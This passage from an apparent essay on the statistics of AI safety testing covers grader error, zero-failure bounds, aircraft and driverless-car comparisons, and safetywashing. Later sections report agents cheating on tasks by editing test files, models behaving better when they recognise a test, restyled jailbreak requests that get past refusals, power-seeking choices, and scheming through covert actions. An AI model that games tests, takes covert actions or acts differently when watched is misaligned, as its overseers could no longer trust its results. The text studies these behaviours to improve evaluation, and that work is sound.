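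If the developer then halves the true failure rate to 0.1%, the reported rate falls only to 1.09%. The false alarms hide most of the improvement and add noise. The table gives the number of prompts needed per model to detect a halving with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| True failure rates | Reported rates | Prompts, perfect grader | Prompts, imperfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 10.4% and 5.7% | 430 | 520 |
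| 1% and 0.5% | 1.94% and 1.47% | 4,700 | 11,900 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.19% and 1.09% | 23,500 | 200,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.09% and 1.05% | 47,000 | 750,000 |

The same grader does little harm when the failure rate is 10%, but at 0.2% it means that over eight times as much testing is needed. At the lower rate, almost all responses are safe, so wrongly marking 1% of them as unsafe produces more false failures than there are real ones.

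The table is also based on the assumption that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on both models, which is probably the more fragile assumption. If the grader's specificity were 99.1% on one model's answers and 99.0% on the other's, the reported rates would differ by 0.1 points even if the models were equally safe. That difference is as large as the effect of the halving, and adding prompts would not remove it. A small difference in style could cause it, for example if one model adds more background detail to its refusals.

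Low grader sensitivity makes a model look safer than it is. If a grader caught only one unsafe response in five and raised no false alarms, a model with a 1% failure rate would score 99.8% instead of 99%.

### How accurate graders are

The measured accuracy of automated judges varies a great deal with the task. The worst case here comes from *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested a judge on conversations in which AI agents carried out transactions for customers. The judge caught only about a fifth of the defects. In one batch it reported none, although human reviewers confirmed 23.

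*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) evaluated a language model as a judge of whether programming agents had cheated, for instance by editing the files that tested their code. Compared with human review, the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. This matches what Zaremba and colleagues found when an attack had to produce one exact word.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made a similar point. The grader had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. If a grader with that specificity were used to detect safety failures, a model that never failed would still appear to fail 3.2% of the time.

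None of these graders judged harmful content, so a developer can't use their results to estimate the grader error on a test like Anthropic's. But the results suggest that 99% specificity is a fairly generous assumption for any grading that takes judgement.

A grader can also estimate a rate well while being unreliable about individual answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether a model's recommended products existed in a catalogue. The grader made 8 false alarms and missed 16 cases, but these errors partly cancelled, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. Near the top of a safety benchmark, there are too few real failures for missed cases to cancel the false alarms.

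One way to avoid the problem is to design tests that don't need a judge. Efroni (2026) notes that people and language models can both be unreliable at detecting cheating, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants known opportunities to cheat in each task, and a program can check whether the agent used them. This works for cheating on a computer task, but it's hard to see how a program could check whether an answer about drugs is too detailed.

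### Correcting for the grader

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply it to autograders. It solves the earlier equation for the true rate:

estimated true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

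In the worked example, this gives (0.0119 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.2%, the true rate. But people have to label a sample of responses to measure the sensitivity and specificity, and near the top of a benchmark the result depends almost entirely on the specificity.

Suppose the true rate is 0.2% and the developer corrects the measured rate assuming a specificity of 99%. The corrected rate is 0.41% if the specificity is actually 98.8%, and slightly below zero if it is actually 99.2%.

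An estimate of the specificity can easily be off by 0.2 points. If people check 1,000 safe responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10, the estimated specificity is 99%, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.6 points. The corrected failure rate is then 0.2%, give or take about 0.7 points. Narrowing the margin on the specificity to ±0.05 points would take about 150,000 hand-labelled responses, which would defeat the purpose of using a grader.

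In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate is under 3.2%. That threshold is the false alarm rate estimated from 3 mistakes in 94 examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The correction also doesn't help when a grader reports no failures, as in the batch with 23 confirmed defects, because a reported rate of zero can't be scaled up.

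*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also notes that a developer can reuse the grader's accuracy figures across several models only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them.

The same paper describes another correction, PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in the hand-labelled sample and uses the grader only to adjust it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets out a closely related estimator alongside Rogan and Gladen's. Starting from the hand-labelled rate is better when failures are rare. If people label 1,000 random responses from a model with a 0.2% failure rate, their labels alone give a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, while uncertainty about the grader's specificity gives the Rogan–Gladen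 estimate a standard error of about 0.34 points. Even so, the sample would contain only about two failures, so the margin of error would still be larger than the failure rate.

A simpler approach for rare failures is to have people check every response the grader flags. If they reliably reject the false alarms, the reported rates in the worked example become 0.19% and 0.095%, and detecting the halving takes about 24,700 prompts per model instead of 200,000. The grader would flag fewer than 300 responses per model, which a small team could read in a few days.

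Human review wouldn't find the failures that the grader missed, and it depends on reviewers agreeing on what counts as harmful. Reviewers should also judge each response without knowing the grader's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed people the grader's verdict, which the paper acknowledges may have biased their answers towards it.

### When the test changes

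Developers keep revising their tests, and a revision can move a score by more than any of the errors discussed above. OpenAI's listed score for GPT-5.1 on non-violent crime rose by 15 points between two system cards in 2026 (see the section on ceiling effects). Adding many more prompts to either version of the test would not have made the two scores easier to compare.

Scores on Anthropic's test of harmful requests can be confusing to compare over time. In February 2026, Anthropic listed four models with scores between 97.95% and 99.69%. In September, it listed five newer models, which scored between 94.67% and 97.09% without a system prompt. Taken literally, the lowest failure rate among the listed models rose more than ninefold in seven months, from 0.31% to 2.91%.

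The models are very unlikely to have gotten that much worse. By September the test covered 16 policy areas instead of 15, and Anthropic says scores for earlier models differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates". But the two tables have no model in common, so we can't tell from them how much of the change comes from the test and how much from the models.

Scoring even one older model on both versions of the test would have helped a lot. If its score fell by two points on the new version, a reader could attribute roughly two points of the newer models' drop to the revision. This estimate is inexact because the new prompts may be harder for some models than for others, but it's far better than comparing scores across versions with no shared model.

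Anthropic used an even better method for the automated hacking attacker that makes up to 400 calls per session. Before testing Fable 5.1, it removed two broken tasks, added seven, and moved one of the graders to a newer model. It then tested three earlier models again on the revised version, so all four scores come from the same test.

Grading rules can change too. When Anthropic replaced its old influence operations test, it began to count partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful, even if the model stopped before finishing. A change like that can lower a model's score even if its answers stay the same.

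### Reading Claude's scores

Within one table the version of the test is the same for every model, which leaves the other errors. These are Anthropic's September scores for two models on its harmful request test:

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0.01 points |
| No system prompt | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 2.27 points |

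The margin for a difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the app, this is about ±0.11 points, roughly ten times the difference, so the scores give no reason to think that either model is safer there.

These results don't show that the models are equally safe either. If the margins are 95% intervals, as the figures from February suggest, the difference between the models would have to be about 0.15 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Both models fail about 0.47% of the time, so the test might well miss a difference even if one model had almost a third fewer failures than the other.

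Without a system prompt, the margin for the difference is about ±0.76 points, and the observed gap is three times that. Sampling error is a very poor explanation for it. (The margin for Fable 5.1 is oddly wide, at 3.5 times the margin for Fable 5. The higher failure rate accounts for a factor of only 1.3, so the score may rest on about a seventh as many responses.)

The gap is therefore a real difference in what the grader flagged, but that doesn't mean Fable 5.1 does 2.27 points more harm, because Anthropic's conservative grading flagged many mild answers about illegal substances. A more lenient grader might have found a much smaller gap in the same answers. The error bars don't account for the choice of grading rules, because they only measure how much the score would change with different prompts or runs.

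### Can 0.8% and 1.1% be told apart?

These errors matter most in rankings of the safest models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs, and one cheating run would give a rate of 0.8%. A rate of 1.1% isn't possible with 125 equally weighted runs, so some scenarios must have more than one variant. Still, the number of cheating runs is probably tiny for both models.

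Faisal also gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had a cheating rate of 4.1%. That is about as wide as one would expect from 140 independent runs. On a test of that size, rates of 0.8% and 1.1% amount to about one cheating run for Astra and one and a half for Sol, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. Gray Swan would need about 16,400 independent runs of each model to detect the difference with 80% power.

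Even the gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 is less certain than it looks. Over 140 runs each, the gap would be about one case of cheating against six, and two models with the same true cheating rate would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The test can still detect larger gaps. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and no plausible error could bring that near 1%.

The usual formula for error bars is also unreliable on tests this small. For one failure in 125 runs, it gives a 95% interval from −0.8% to 2.4%, even though a cheating rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. An exact calculation that treats the runs as independent gives an interval from about 0.02% to 4.4%. The upper end is more than five times the measured rate of 0.8%, and it would be higher still if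 runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome.

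## What a test with no observed failures can show

A model that passes every test case has a measured failure rate of zero, but its true rate could still be well above that. The usual formula for error bars doesn't help, because it gives a margin of zero when there are no failures. A different calculation gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures.

### The rule of three

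If a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model shows no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 prompts without a failure and 0.3% after 1,000. To bound the failure rate at one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

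One failure raises the bound but doesn't make the test useless. The tester then looks for the failure rate at which one failure or none would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

With one failure in *n* trials, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so a single failure in three million trials raises it from one in a million to about 1.6 in a million. The table gives the number of trials needed to lower the bound to one in a million. It assumes 1,000-token answers, each costing 4 cents at Anthropic's listed price.

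| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Trials needed | Cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3.0 million | $120,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4.7 million | $190,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6.3 million | $250,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10.5 million | $420,000 |

These are small sums for a large AI developer. Grading costs extra, and a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would flag about 30,000 in the clean test. Writing millions of realistic prompts that aren't just variations on each other is probably harder than paying for the answers. Costs also rise quickly with longer tasks and with lower bounds on the failure rate. If an agent's task takes 100,000 output tokens, three million trials cost $12 million. Bounding the failure rate of single answers at one in a billion costs $120 million.

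A model has to be much safer than the bound to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it needs a failure rate about 58 times lower than the bound.

Testers should also decide in advance what they will do after a failure. Suppose a tester plans three million trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4.7 million. If the extra trials produce no failures, the table seems to justify the original claim. But a model with a true failure rate of one in a million now has a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

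### Why testing fell short for aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, this requirement isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

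In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a system. A flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000 of them.

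Predicting future reliability from past bug fixes didn't solve the problem either. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the reliability an aircraft needs and found that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

Littlewood and Strigini describe diminishing returns from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures grew only 3.7-fold. The failure rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of testing time, much like the illustrative curve without a floor. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems,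 about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new bug, and engineers can rule that out only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A developer who retrains a model after a failed test likewise needs a long run of new trials without a failure, because the earlier clean trials were of a different model.

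Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes about 1.3 years. Chatbots are closer to this exception than flight computers are, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, which makes three million trials feasible.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheaper computing has made very extensive testing possible, but engineers must then ask whether they can trust the test setup and the program that judges the results. If there is a 2% chance that a grader can't recognise some kind of failure at all, more trials won't remove that doubt. They also reject the fixed limits on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000, that other writers have attributed to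 their earlier paper. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone is willing to pay for.

### Deaths and injuries in driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

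That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human rate, the developer would need 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

By the end of June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five US metropolitan areas with no human driver. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its published rates and differences imply roughly these totals:

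| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,023 | 182 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 |
| Deaths, at the 2013 national rate | 3 | Not reported separately |

The precision of a comparison depends more on the number of events than on the number of miles. With 182 injury crashes, Waymo's rate is known to within about 15%, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 182 and 1,023. Three serious crashes give a much rougher estimate, but the top of its 95% interval is about nine, which is still far below 58.

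With only three deaths expected, even zero deaths would barely be enough to show that the cars do no worse than human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries. The national rate is also a rough benchmark, because it includes motorcycles and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers passenger vehicles on surface streets.

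Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that they injure people no more often than human drivers do. Showing the same for deaths would take about 70 times as many miles, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

Estimating a rare outcome from a common one can mislead, because a drop in one may not mean a similar drop in the other. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. The reduction was larger for serious crashes, but there's no general reason to expect that. A chatbot that gives fewer bad answers about illegal drugs may be no less likely to help someone make a weapon.

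Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, so they describe the latest version only if it is about as safe as the earlier ones. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results may not hold on other roads, however many miles the cars drive on mapped urban ones.

### 6,700 attacks on Claude Fable 5.1

How representative a test is matters even more when attackers choose the inputs. Anthropic reports that an outside tester, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts to Claude Fable 5.1 and obtained nothing that could be weaponised. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/6,700, or 0.045%, which is about one in 2,200.

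The 0.045% figure doesn't bound the failure rate on anything outside the test, because 10a Labs didn't draw its prompts at random from a larger collection. If it had drawn them at random from a collection of a million, it could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about 450 of the million would produce something dangerous on a single try. But attackers choose their prompts deliberately, and nobody has a list of all future attacks to draw from.

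The failure rate in real use could be much lower or much higher than 0.045%. Most users never ask for anything close to a weapon, so the rate over all traffic is probably far lower. It could be close to 100% among attackers who use a trick that 10a Labs didn't try. Testing another 6,700 prompts of the same kinds would halve the calculated bound without making such a trick any less likely to exist.

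The test is better evidence of how much effort an attack takes. An attacker with similar skills and ideas would probably also need thousands of attempts, and might never succeed. If the same prompts had worked on an earlier model, that would also be good evidence that Fable 5.1 is harder to attack by those methods. After a clean result, a developer would probably learn more by hiring a second team with different methods than by paying the first team to continue.

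### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

When a tester takes one answer per prompt and records only whether it was safe, a lot of information is lost. Two prompts may both get a safe answer even though one of them is a thousand times more likely to get an unsafe one. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Their method has five steps:

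1. Collect a sample of prompts, say 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate each prompt's chance of producing an unsafe answer, *p*. For one exact harmful sentence, the tester can calculate *p* from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. For harmful answers in general, the tester has to sample many answers to each prompt and count the unsafe ones.
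3. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most failure-prone of the *N* prompts.

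The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line on this scale.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing an unsafe answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it follows a straight line when plotted against the number of prompts, with both on log scales, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts.

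| Number of prompts | Chance of failure per try on the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If a tester took one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, all the answers would almost certainly be safe. The rule of three would then put the average failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the tester could not tell from this result that a million prompts would probably include one that produces an unsafe answer about once in 15 tries.

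Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

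Most of those forecasts were for one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to measure but not quite what a developer wants to know. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key term, such as the name of an ingredient. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst prompt would fail on more than half of its tries.

The researchers also forecast how often system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the more useful cases, where no prompt in the small test had made the model more likely than not to choose such an answer.

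The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. It also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data. The researchers checked forecasts up to a thousand times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. The line also depends on only ten points, so a slightly different sample can change the forecast a lot, and the method gives no margin of error.

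A very safe model may not provide even those ten points. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would cost about $4,000 at 4 cents an answer, far less than three million trials would cost. But 100 answers usually can't distinguish a one-in-10,000 chance of failure from zero, so most or all of the estimates could be zero. Jones and colleagues increased the number of answers to 500 per prompt for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced a failure.

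They also suggest running the forecast during deployment. The prompts would then come from real use, and the developer could keep checking whether the line was still straight. This seems better than a single forecast before release, although some failures could happen before the forecast gave any warning.

### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results. A developer usually knows more, including how earlier models behaved and what protections surround the new one. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior belief, then update that belief with the test results.

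Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate. After *n* clean trials, this observer's chance of seeing another *m* without a failure is

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

After three million trials without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next three million will also have none. The chance of no failures in a billion requests is 0.3%.

In the simplest version of their model, favourable prior evidence works like extra clean trials. If the prior belief is equivalent to *b* clean trials, *n* + *b* replaces *n* in the formula. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The prior belief then has to be equivalent to 999,000 hours of failure-free testing, so it provides nearly all of the confidence.

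The record of earlier products rarely justifies a belief that strong. If all ten products built by some method met a safety target, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%. Even that estimate is valid only if the observer knows that the first ten met the target and that the new product resembles them. AI models can get worse from one release to the next, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on single harmful requests.

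Engineers can also gain confidence by testing a structure under a heavier load than it will ever carry. Software usually has no single kind of stress that makes failure steadily more likely, and chatbots don't seem to either. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on hard conversations about sexual content, but was predicted to fail more often in ordinary traffic.

Layers of protection look more promising. Suppose one attack in 1,000 succeeds against a model, and a separate classifier misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail in only one attack in a million, and a developer could establish each layer's failure rate with about 3,000 trials in which that layer never failed.

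But Littlewood and Strigini point out that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. An attack that disguises a request well enough to fool the model may fool the classifier too. To measure how often both fail together, the developer would need about as many trials as for testing the whole system. For this reason, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very low failure rates.

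Good engineering can also be evidence that a program has no faults of a certain kind. Littlewood and Strigini discuss this possibility in their 2011 paper. It is reasonable to hope for in a small program with a clear specification, but much less plausible for a chatbot that samples its answers, since Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have a small but nonzero chance of producing a harmful answer. The strongest prior evidence comes from restrictions outside the model. If an agent has no access to a company's payment system, the developer doesn't need three million trials to know that the agent can't use that system to send money.

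## Whether a higher score means lower risk

Suppose a developer spends more safety compute on a model and its score rises from 99.0% to 99.5%. The test is large enough to rule out chance, the grader is accurate, and both versions of the model took the same test. There are still four possible explanations for the gain:

- The model behaves more safely in general.
- It has learned to refuse requests worded like the ones in the test.
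- It is more capable overall, and the test partly measures capability.
- It recognises the test and behaves better because of that.

If a model scores higher because it behaves more safely in general, the risk to real users falls. If it scores higher because it has learned the test's wording or recognises the test, the risk may not fall at all. Greater capability can raise the score and lower the risk, but the developer might have got the same gain without the extra safety compute, and a more capable model can also do more damage when it fails.

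A developer can often tell these explanations apart by changing the test and checking whether the gain survives.

| Explanation | New requests in the same style | Same requests, reworded | Same requests, fewer signs of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer in general | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays |
| Learned the wording | Mostly stays | Shrinks | Mostly stays |
| Greater capability | Stays | Stays | Stays |
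| Recognises the test | Stays | Mostly stays | Shrinks |

Greater capability produces the same pattern of results as safer behaviour, so telling them apart requires another comparison with an equally capable model that didn't get the extra safety work. Real results will rarely fit the table neatly, because several causes can contribute to one gain and rewording a request may also make it look less like a test.

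### Learning the wording

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested 31 models on harmful requests from a public safety benchmark and on the same requests rewritten in unfamiliar styles. In their original form, the requests succeeded 3.84% of the time. The overall success rate was 55.75%. (The paper also gives 55.14% for the restyled requests alone. The two figures don't quite fit together, since including the original requests should lower the average, but both are more than 14 times the rate for the originals.)

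The restyled requests also changed which developer looked safer. Anthropic's models failed on 16.73% of them, the lowest rate of any developer, while those of the Chinese company MiniMax failed on 29.24%. The gaps the paper reports between restyled and original requests imply that the failure rates on the originals were about 2.7% for Anthropic and 0.3% for MiniMax. Someone choosing between the two by the original test would therefore have picked MiniMax, although the difference on that test may come from only a few failures.

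Galisai and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a high score on plainly worded requests is a poor guide to how a model handles disguised ones. They are weaker evidence that models are overfitted to the test's wording. A model might fail on a restyled request because it doesn't work out what the user wants, even if its safety training had been as general as possible. The researchers also didn't compare versions of one model before and after extra safety training, which is the comparison a developer needs to judge a particular gain in score.

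Suppose extra training cuts a model's failure rate from 4% to 2% on the original requests and from 56% to 54% on the restyled ones. Both rates fall by two percentage points, but the training removes half of the failures on the original requests and less than 4% of those on the restyled ones. Most of the benefit would then depend on how the requests are worded. If the rate on the restyled requests had also halved, to 28%, the benefit would have carried over in full.

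There is some evidence that refusals carry over from one style to another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks, and the restyled one grouped with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another test of harmful requests. Models that refused more on one tended to refuse more on the others. Part of what carries over is a general readiness to refuse, which also causes over-refusal. The pattern comes from comparing models that differ enormously in safety, so it may not hold for the last half point of improvement on one model.

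Much smaller changes in wording can also matter, though less consistently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that presenting requests as hypothetical lowered outright refusals by 5.8 points across 37 open-weight models. Of 140 framing effects tested on HarmBench, 21 were statistically significant, and the largest raised compliance by 30 points. If framing made no difference, about seven would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. So the effect is real for some models and framings, but most comparisons showed no clear change.

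A safety gain that is limited to plainly worded requests could still prevent a lot of casual misuse, because few ordinary users disguise what they want. It would do much less to stop someone who is willing to rephrase a request after a refusal.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

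| Benchmark | A higher score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
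| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They also found that arguments about what a test ought to measure were a poor guide to which benchmarks correlated with capability, so they recommend that every new safety benchmark report this correlation.

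The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues measured calibration with two standard metrics. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because its formula also rewards correct answers. The other metric, which measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20.

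A gain that comes from capability can still help users. If a larger model repeats fewer medical myths, fewer people get bad advice. But the developer shouldn't count that gain as a return on safety compute, because it would have happened without it. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend putting safety effort into problems that will persist as models grow.

Their models, such as Llama 3 70B, are now far behind the leading ones, but a more recent analysis reaches similar conclusions. *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026 by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The researchers didn't specify which benchmarks were supposed to measure safety, but the method still found two main dimensions, which they identified as safety and general reasoning. It found the same two each time they repeated the analysis.

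Tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests mostly correlated with the safety dimension. BBQ, a test of social bias that developers often list under safety, correlated much more strongly with reasoning, perhaps because its questions require a model to keep track of who did what. Models that reasoned better scored lower on WMDP, as in 2024, because models score higher on that benchmark when they don't provide dangerous knowledge.

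Ai2 also found differences within single benchmarks. WildJailbreak contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious. Scores on the harmful requests correlated with safety, while scores on the harmless ones correlated more closely with reasoning. A developer that averages the two scores could therefore raise its model's safety score partly by improving the model's reasoning.

The analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues covered only safety benchmarks, so it can't directly separate safety from capability. It does show that one safety score can be a poor predictor of another, since truthfulness and strictness in refusing had a correlation of only 0.01. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* likewise describes safety benchmarks as targeting different kinds of harm rather than one shared ability.

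Safetywashing is therefore a serious concern for tests of truthfulness, bias and moral knowledge, but a much smaller one for the refusal tests where scores now reach 99%. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, though, because a test that scored models at random would also have a correlation of about zero.

A developer can estimate how much of a gain comes from greater capability by fitting a trend between capability and safety scores in its earlier models. Suppose the old model scored 98.0%, the new one scores 99.0%, and the trend predicts 98.8% for a model as capable as the new one. Then greater capability could explain all but about 0.2 points of the gain. But a trend fitted to a handful of models is rough, and near the ceiling its error could easily exceed 0.2 points. Training the same model with and without the extra safety work is a much better comparison if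 the developer has the resources.

### Recognising the test

The strongest public evidence that recognising a test can distort a safety result comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports measurements of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against such behaviour and reason about them before acting.

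| Test | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

The covert action tests covered more than 180 simulated environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, for different uses, so the models are unlikely to have improved just by learning the wording of the training environments. Greater capability is also an unlikely explanation, because the experiment compared each model with a further-trained version of itself.

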